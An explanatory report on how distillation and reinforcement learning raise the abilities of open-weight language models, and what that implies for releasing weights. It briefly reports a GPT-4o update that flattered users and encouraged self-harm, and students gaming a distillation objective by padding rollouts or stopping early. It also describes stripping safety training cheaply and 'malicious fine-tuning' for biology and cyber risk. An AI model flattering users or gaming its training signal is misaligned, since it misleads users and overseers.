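# How distillation and reinforcement learning raise the abilities of open-weight AI models, and what this means for releasing them

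## What is an open-weight model, and what can others do to it after release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Examples include the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen families, all from Chinese companies, and gpt-oss from OpenAI. Claude and the main GPT models are closed, which means their developers keep the parameters on servers they control, and customers send text in and get text back.

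Other people can keep training an open-weight model after its release, which can change what it is able to do. The two methods most relevant here are distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger model, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts at tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, found that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models. The decision to publish a model therefore depends partly on how far such training can raise its abilities, and on whether its dangerous abilities rise along with the useful ones.

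Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data or training code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include all three. Someone who wants to improve a model can still do a great deal with the weights alone.

### How a language model comes to be

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are used to produce any one piece of text.

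Those pieces, called tokens, are words or chunks of words. A model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete (Lambert, *Lecture 1*). After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". All training adjusts the weights to change these probabilities.

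Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Anyone who downloads it gets the benefit of pre-training without paying for it.

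Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts paired with good responses. A hospital might use radiology reports, and a company building a chatbot would use conversations in which the assistant behaves well.

In distillation the good responses come from another model. The stronger model is the teacher and the one in training is the student. In its simplest form, off-policy distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, often including the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. As the AI company Thinking Machines explains in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student can copy the teacher's chosen tokens or match the teacher's whole set of next-token probabilities at each step. Both aim at the same target, and the probabilities carry more information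 per token. (In the newer on-policy form, the student writes and the teacher scores every token.)

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, without example answers to copy. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, receives a reward, and training makes the tokens in high-reward rollouts more probable. When a computer can check the result, by comparing a number or running a test suite, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model learns little from each attempt. In Thinking Machines' example, a model that answers "21" to a math problem learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it got the order of operations wrong or made a mistake in the arithmetic.

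### What a download gives that an account does not

The company that hosts a closed model usually surrounds it with filters, separate programs that detect harmful requests and block harmful answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone with the weights can trivially disable these filters. They can simply run the model without them. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take slightly more work to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of the 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

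Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on any data, by any method, for as long as they can pay for it. Some hosts sell fine-tuning of closed models, and researchers have used one such service to remove a closed model's protections. But the host runs the training on its own machines, so it can inspect the data, refuse the job or close the account.

Anyone with the weights can also compute the exact probability of every possible next token at any point in any text, including text that another model wrote. A customer of a hosted model sees only what the provider chooses to return. This difference matters for on-policy distillation, which depends on the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. With a published model, anyone can compute those probabilities without limit.

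Finally, a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues note people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites that host model files can delete them, which stops many casual users, but existing copies keep working and circulating.

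Licences and hardware somewhat limit what people can do with open weights after downloading them. Some licences set conditions. Kimi K3's, for example, requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. These licences are contracts, however, and Lambert observes that courts have not tested many of their terms. Hardware is the more practical limit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse at the frontier among well-resourced groups. It adds that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no skill can then download.

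Supporters of open models value these same freedoms because they let outsiders study a model and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. The 2026 dispute over open weights is about how to weigh these benefits against the loss of control over released models.

### How researchers measure the gain

Most of the evidence about further training comes from tests that a computer can mark. Some of these are mathematics competitions, usually AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 2024 edition has 30 problems over two papers, so a gain of ten percentage points means three more problems solved. Other tests use programming contests. LiveCodeBench collects contest problems and runs each program a model writes against test cases. It also records when each problem was published, so testers can use only problems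 newer than the model's training data.

SWE-bench is closer to paid work. It gives the model a real software project and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests to check whether the model's changes fixed the bug. The original benchmark uses Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers other languages.

All of these scores are less reliable than their precision suggests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model by the maker of an AI code editor, gives several reasons. The problems and their solutions are public and leak into training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the test, after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. The fixes are also small, with a median of 7 to 10 changed lines. The software around the model, called its "harness", also affects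 the score. Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own harness, while Moonshot's published figure was 73.0%. This eight-point difference for the same model is as large as many of the improvements that developers announce.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, because software picks tokens partly at random. Ordinary accuracy, written pass@1, is the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt. The measure pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, testers generate a larger number n of attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one success:

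$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance of drawing nothing but failures. Averaging over all the problems gives the score.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10. Suppose one model solves half the problems every time and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. A second model with an even chance of solving each problem on any attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training then makes the second model solve every problem every time, its pass@1 doubles while its pass@10 hardly changes. Researchers therefore cite both measures when they argue over whether training has taught a model something new or only made it more consistent.

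All these tests measure capability uplift, the rise in what a model can do after further training. Human uplift is the help a model gives a person. To measure it, researchers compare people who do a task with the model to people who do it without. A ten-point gain on AIME is capability uplift, but it doesn't show whether a novice would do better at anything with the model's help. Most measurements are of capability uplift, although much of the worry about releasing weights is about human uplift.

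### Student, teacher, starting point

A published model can figure in later uplift in three ways, and a single model can do all of them at once.

Others can use an open-weight model as the student in distillation without the developer's involvement or knowledge. Thinking Machines did this with Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had no part in the work. It fine-tuned the model on QwQ-32B's responses to 400,000 prompts. QwQ-32B is a larger Alibaba model trained to reason at length. The student then scored 60% on AIME 2024, and a round of on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised its score to 70%.

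An open-weight model can be used as a teacher, meaning that its outputs are used to train other models. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train older Qwen models that were already publicly available. Thinking Machines reports that the version with 7 billion parameters then reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 and the one with 14 billion reached 69.7%. Releasing a strong reasoning model can therefore make it possible to improve weaker models that people downloaded long before.

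An open-weight model can also be the starting point for a new product. The best-documented case is Cursor's Composer 2, which the company launched on 19 March 2026 without naming the underlying model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer intercepted the Cursor editor's network traffic and found an identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl", and that Cursor confirmed within hours that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The use was legitimate, under a commercial arrangement that Moonshot acknowledged.

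Cursor had first continued the pre-training on a large body of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning to coding tasks in an environment that closely imitated its own editor. Its technical report allows a comparison with the model it began from (all figures are percentages):

| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
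| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's very large gain on CursorBench is the least reliable sign of its general ability. Cursor drew that test from its own engineers' sessions, which keeps the answers out of other companies' training data, but it also trained Composer 2 in the same harness and for the same kind of request. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the gain is still 11 to 14 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it almost disappears if Moonshot's figure is used as the baseline, and Cursor calls the two models similar there.

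Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as had gone into the model it downloaded, far more than a hobbyist could get from a rented chip. But this is a company's statement about itself, and it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor's training. The Kimi base may well have supplied most of the model's knowledge.

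*Introducing Composer 2.5* states that Cursor built the model from the same weights as its previous one. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of 85% for Cursor's share of the model's total compute, which would be nearly six times the compute used for the base model. In independent tests of coding agents, reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63, against 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model ran in its own maker's harness at a high reasoning setting. So by May 2026, a company that had not pre-trained a large model could come within a few points of the leading closed models in one field, coding, by starting from another company's weights.

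### What a developer has to test

When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives the world that model and every model that others can make from it or with its help. Before release, the developer can test only the model it has. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, conclude that a risk assessment should cover the ability that a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning, across a range of possible variants.

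Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. The training raised performance, especially in biology, but on average the model still performed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. The experiment covered only the training methods OpenAI had in the summer of 2025, and anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can now train it with the methods and teacher models available in December 2026.

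## How does on-policy distillation work, and when does it fail?

On-policy distillation grew out of a weakness in plain imitation. The best-known example of imitation is the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output and released in January 2025. Reinforcement learning produced R1's reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), but DeepSeek used none on the smaller models (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). Imitation alone worked very well. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 scores 50.4% on AIME 2024, while Meta's own chat version of the same model scores 6.3%.

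DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a smaller model, but this worked less well than distillation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports benchmark averages of 58.45 for that model and 71.55 for its distilled counterpart. The French company Mistral also found that distillation did better, but the gap was much smaller, with scores of 58.91 for reinforcement learning and 60.71 for distillation.

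The weakness of this training is that the student learns only to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If the student makes an algebra mistake that R1 would never make, it has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training data, and further mistakes become more likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this argument to DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2011. If a learner errs with a small probability ε at each step on the expert's path, and may keep erring once it has left that path, the worst-case total error over T steps grows as εT² rather than εT. Doubling the length of an answer can therefore quadruple the error, which matters for reasoning models because they write thousands of tokens per answer.

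### The loop

The remedy is for the student to write and the teacher to mark. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tested an early version on models far weaker than today's. The version now in wide use has four steps, which Thinking Machines published with code in October 2025:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a rollout, mistakes included. Software records the probability the student gave to each token it chose.
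2. The rollout passes through the teacher once. The teacher writes nothing. It only supplies the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens at that point.
3. For each token, software subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. An update to the student's weights makes tokens with a positive result more probable and tokens with a negative result less probable, in proportion to the size of the result. The student then writes new rollouts.

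The result of step 3 is the token's advantage. For a prompt $x$ and a token $y_t$ that follows the tokens $y_{<t}$, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $\pi_S$ for the student's, it is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Three tokens show how it behaves:

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
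| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.18 | slightly less probable |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | −3.0 | much less probable |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.1 | more probable |

Nothing in this loop checks whether the final answer is right. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the question requires knowing that ice cubes melt in a frying pan, but a small Qwen student treated it as pure arithmetic. A much larger Qwen teacher, which solves the problem, heavily penalized the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. Reinforcement learning would have marked the answer wrong without locating the mistake.

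### Reverse and forward KL

Averaged over the student's own choices, the advantage is the negative of a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Forward KL swaps the two models. At a single position, with $v$ running over all possible tokens:

$$\text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} \qquad \text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}$$

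Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Ordinary imitation of a teacher's text minimises forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to text that is likely under the teacher, whereas reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to text that is unlikely under the teacher.

Suppose the teacher assigns 49% probability to each of two good ways of starting a proof and 2% to a bad one. A narrow student assigns 98% to one good start and 1% to each of the others. A broad student assigns 30% to each good start and 40% to the bad one. Forward KL is 1.58 for the narrow student and 0.42 for the broad one, so minimizing it favors the broad student, which often starts badly. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the narrow student and 0.90 for the broad one, so minimizing it favors the narrow student, which nearly always uses the same good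 start. When a small model cannot learn everything its teacher can do, the narrow student is often better.

The drawback is that the loop scores only tokens the student generates. If the right continuation has almost no chance of appearing, the teacher almost never scores it. Penalising a bad token helps little because, as Song and Zheng explain, the update raises the probability of each alternative in proportion to its current probability, so a good but very unlikely token gains almost nothing. For this reason, Thinking Machines first trained the student by ordinary imitation, which can introduce new behaviour, and then used the on-policy loop.

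### What it costs

The most cited evidence for on-policy distillation comes from Alibaba's work on Qwen3. The company took a student model already trained by off-policy distillation and continued its training in two ways. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
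| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| or on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on both tests with a tenth of the computing. But the GPU hours leave out the computing used to train the teacher, which reinforcement learning doesn't need. The saving is therefore smaller than the table suggests for a developer that has to build its own teacher, though someone who can download a teacher for free does benefit from it.

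Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in a simpler form. Its student rose from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 after about 150 update steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than reaching 70% by more imitation would have. It did not run the additional imitation, but extrapolated from the trend that the student would need about 2 million prompts instead of the original 400,000.

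The factor of 9 applies when someone has already published the teacher's answers. Imitation then requires only the computation to train the student, 1.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, against 1.7 × 10²⁰ for on-policy distillation, including the teacher's scoring. The factor of 30 applies to a new task with no such dataset, where the teacher must first write all the answers, bringing the total for imitation to 4.9 × 10²¹. Thinking Machines also gives a factor of 18, which assumes an existing dataset but compares GPU hours instead of operations. It is higher than 9 because chips can score many tokens in parallel.

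All three factors leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. The company's figures imply that including them reduces the saving over the whole path from the base model to about three to four and a half times.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computing. Distillation on a single maths problem, with 5,120 rollouts, also came close to the teacher's level. The company interprets this as evidence that reinforcement learning spends most of its computing on trying many approaches to find one that works, and that distillation skips this search. A developer that publishes the weights of a model trained this way also publishes the result of a search that took a lot of computing.

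Imitation can sometimes work as well as on-policy distillation, though. The Qwen3 comparison was between on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, not an equal budget of further imitation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (October 2026) found that carefully tuned off-policy methods could combine the skills of several specialist teachers in one student about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites earlier work in which imitation matched the teacher when student and teacher shared a base model. This fits the DAgger argument, since a student that already writes much like its teacher rarely strays into unfamiliar text.

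### Teachers that do not help

A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a stronger student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared training runs that differed only in the teacher. They concluded that distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher knows something the student's training has not already covered. They measured compatibility by overlap. At each position in the student's text, they listed each model's most likely tokens, usually the top 16, and calculated the share that appeared on both lists.

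To test compatibility, they used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was Alibaba's finished chat model with its long reasoning switched off. The other was a base model that the researchers had trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. The GRPO teacher overlapped more with the student at the start and produced better results. The overlap converged later in training, but the gap in the students' scores remained.

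In the test of new knowledge, the student was R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. Surprisingly, it did not improve at all when its teacher was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model distilled in the same way from the same original model. When its teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which is no larger than the student, it closed more than 80% of the gap between their scores. Several of the same researchers had earlier made JustRL-1.5B by giving this student further reinforcement learning. Overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful run but hardly changed in the failed one.

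Li and colleagues then reversed the roles, using JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own version from before reinforcement learning as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. It fell to the same level with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. On-policy distillation copies how a teacher writes, and a benchmark score is a poor guide to that. A new open-weight model's value as a teacher therefore depends less on its size than on whether its developer gave it training that the student lacks.

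Researchers disagree about why a strong teacher fails. Li and colleagues found that the failed teacher tended to score correct rollouts above incorrect ones, about as reliably as the successful teacher did. They suspect that its corrections at different tokens partly cancel out, but they did not test this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, gave a different explanation after experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and four teachers. Their strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra GRPO training, scored the student's wrong rollouts higher than its right ones. The student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025.

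That failure may depend on details of the run, since the paper's main results give 13.5% for what appears to be the same pairing with the same settings. It also depended on the student. When Wang and colleagues switched the student to Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, the 4-billion-parameter teacher beat a smaller one on three of four competitions.

Li and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a cold start, in which the student imitated 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation began. This student finished well ahead of one that skipped this step, although it also had more training in total. The second remedy was to use prompts like those in the teacher's own training. Keeping the same maths problems but changing the instruction about how to present the answer improved results on all three competitions. Using the problems the teacher had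 trained on also helped, but it made the student's output less varied, so the researchers suggest mixing in other problems.

### Runs that collapse

Some runs start well and then break down. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learning logic puzzles improved at first, collapsed midway through training, and never fully caught up with its teacher.

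One cause is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When it falls too fast, the student writes nearly the same thing every time and no longer tries alternatives it could learn from. The logarithm in the advantage makes this more likely because it has no lower limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the advantage is −12.9, which outweighs dozens of ordinary corrections. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in early training on mathematics, the most negative 1% of tokens supplied about 96% of the update's force. Within ten steps, the student's per-token probability for its own original solutions had fallen to about 40% of its starting value.

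A badly matched teacher makes this worse. Ko and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with a teacher from another family, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The student's AIME 2024 score fell from 28.6% to 13.3%, although the teacher scored 55.6%. Their remedy limits how negative an advantage can be and, later in training, applies corrections only where the student is unsure. With this remedy, the student reached 32.1% with the same teacher. With a well-matched teacher, it reached 41.6%, compared with 37.1% for the standard method.

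Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, compared several such remedies on the same student with a well-matched teacher, averaging over three mathematics competitions:

| Treatment of extreme tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 41.3 |
| Standard method | 46.8 |
| Limit the penalty | 47.9 |
| Ignore the token | 47.7 |
| Show the teacher's preferred tokens instead, using forward KL | 49.0 |
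| Full method of Xing and colleagues | 49.9 |

The improvements over the standard method are modest for tests this small.

Another problem is length exploitation, in which a student reduces its penalty by changing the length of its rollout. A student can reach a low exact reverse KL only by doing what the teacher would probably do, which is why Thinking Machines called reverse KL "unhackable". But common implementations average the advantages over the length of the rollout, and Wang and colleagues show how a student can exploit the average. Suppose a wrong solution of 100 tokens has an average advantage of −0.5. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler to which it and the teacher assign the same probability, the average rises to −0.05 and the penalty almost disappears. A student can also write a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem, and stop before the hard part.

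Wang and colleagues saw both happen. In one run the rollouts grew until they hit the length limit, which cut them off before they reached an answer. Accuracy collapsed while the average advantage kept rising. The researchers tried clipping the advantages to a fixed range and compressing them with a logarithm, which turns −3.0 into −1.4 and +1.1 into +0.7. With a well-matched teacher, compression raised the average over seven benchmarks from 28.1 to 30.4. With the stronger but mismatched teacher, compression made almost no difference, but clipping raised the average from 26.7 to 28.1. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 22.4.

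Small students can lose the ability to finish their reasoning even when advantages are clipped. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) clipped every advantage to between −1 and +1 while distilling Qwen3-8B into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, all reasoning at length. Within ten steps, the share of training rollouts in which the 0.6-billion-parameter student ended its reasoning fell from 58% to 11%. This happened because the teacher favoured stopping almost only where the student had already stopped. In a typical rollout that reached the length limit, the teacher's probability of ending the reasoning never exceeded about one in ten million. The largest student ended up with 76% of its teacher's accuracy and the smallest with 34%. When teacher and students answered without long reasoning, the figures were 92% and 55%.

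Long rollouts also make the teacher less reliable, because it has to judge text it would never have written. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over unfinished student solutions. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2. Training worked best when they limited rollouts to between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 or more, it collapsed late in the run, with the disorder starting at the end of the rollouts and spreading towards the beginning. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reproduced the effect in a toy navigation task in which teacher and student headed for different targets. The further apart the targets were, the less useful the teacher's late feedback became.

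Agents that work for hours produce far longer records than these. Li and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, and they doubt that it will extend easily to such long tasks.

### A model as its own teacher

If a good teacher writes like the student but has more information, a natural candidate is the student model itself, given a worked solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. The student is given only the problem and writes a rollout. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model whose prompt also contains a worked solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher only scores the student's tokens and never writes that new solution. Its scores differ from the student's because its prompt includes the answer.

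The gains were largest for the smallest model. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B's average score over three competitions had risen from 37.1% to 42.5%, while GRPO reached 37.7% at its best. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose only from 61.8% to 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best of 64.0%. But self-distillation used far less text, with one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight of up to 16,000 for GRPO. Training the models simply to imitate the same worked solutions made all three sizes worse, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the solutions' concise style.

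Forward KL worked better than reverse KL here, though the best choice depends on the setting. Forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while reverse KL lowered it to 35.0%. Zhao and colleagues also had to clip the scores, because stylistic words, such as those that connect steps of reasoning, produced larger disagreements than the mathematics did.

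Self-distillation does not need a stronger model during training, but it still needs good solutions. In this experiment, a more powerful model had written those solutions.

An earlier version of a model can also serve as its teacher. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

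### What the method needs from the teacher

Anyone with a published model's weights can compute the teacher probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. The teacher and student should also split text into tokens the same way, as models from one family usually do. However, Ko and colleagues got their version to work when the two models had different vocabularies.

Most hosted models do not provide the probabilities. *EvoOPD* (November 2026) describes GPT and Gemini as teachers that generally return only text. The usual way to learn from such a model is still to imitate its answers, according to *SODA* (2026), and that brings back the original weakness.

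Several "black-box" methods try to make up for the missing probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one that trains a separate model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. The student earns a reward when this model classifies its answer as the teacher's. Another method in Song and Zheng's survey compares the teacher's and student's answers, writes a marking scheme for each prompt, and rewards the student for meeting the criteria. Both methods train the student on its own text, which *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats as what separates them from imitation. But each gives only one score for a whole answer, so the feedback is about as sparse as in reinforcement learning.

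A hosted teacher can also read the student's attempt and explain in words what went wrong, as in EvoOPD. Self-distillation can turn such comments into scores for individual tokens. In On-Policy Critique Distillation, a method from Song and Zheng, a frozen copy of the student reads a critic's comments and then scores the student's rollout. This restores detailed feedback without access to the critic's probabilities. However, the scores depend on how the student interprets the comments, so a small model that cannot follow a comment will gain little from it.

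## How does reinforcement learning on code raise a model's ability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only tasks and an automatic way to mark attempts at them, whereas distillation needs a teacher that is already good at the task. Code suits reinforcement learning because programmers already write tests for their programs. Software runs the model's code against the tests and returns a pass or a fail, usually within minutes, without anyone reading the code. A developer can therefore mark millions of attempts.

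Good tests are hard to find. When Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the coding model DeepCoder-14B in 2025, they found that reliable programming problems were scarcer than maths problems with known answers. Some popular collections were too easy for their model, and others had wrong or missing tests. A wrong test can fail a correct program, and training then makes correct code less probable. The team therefore kept a problem only if it had at least five tests and its official solution passed them all, according to *Open, Compact Code Generator*.

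### One step of GRPO

Most of this training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. One step runs as follows:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 32.
2. Software runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Software compares each reward with the group's average to get the attempt's advantage.
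4. An update to the weights makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the others less probable.

For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

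Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a passing attempt included a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the fix. Useful habits stand out only over many attempts, because they turn up more often in the ones that pass. On-policy distillation scores each token separately, so it needs far fewer attempts.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let $r$ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. Training maximises the average over all tokens of

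$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where clip keeps $r$ between the two limits. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on Z.AI's open-weight model of that name, gives values of 0.2 and 0.28 for the two ε terms. Once a token from a good attempt has become 1.28 times as probable as before, the update has nothing to gain by raising it further. A token from a bad attempt stops falling at 0.8 times its old probability.

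Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. For example, a lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while a success in a group where half pass gets +1.00. The cloud company Together AI and the open-source project Agentica left out the division when they trained the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview in 2025, and GLM-5's training on agent tasks uses the plain difference from the mean.

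### Why the starting ability matters

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that a group contains at least one success is $1-(1-q)^G$:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 32 with a success |
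|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |

Larger groups don't solve the problem efficiently. At a 1% pass rate, going from 8 attempts per group to 32 takes four times as much compute and yields 3.6 times as many useful groups. Groups in which every attempt passes also provide no training signal, so as a model improves, it needs harder problems to keep learning.

This is why distillation usually comes first. In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 models and an 8-billion-parameter teacher eight attempts at each of 7,496 maths problems. On 23% of the problems, the teacher succeeded at least once but the 0.6-billion-parameter student never did. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the figure was 7%. On those problems, reinforcement learning in groups of eight would at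 first have had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Imitating a teacher can enable the student to solve such problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then make it reliable. DeepCoder-14B was trained in this order, starting from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. So was Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, which ended up outperforming its teacher.

A developer without a teacher model can start with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful attempts. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied this and then reinforcement learning to a 72-billion-parameter model, and together they raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 39.0%.

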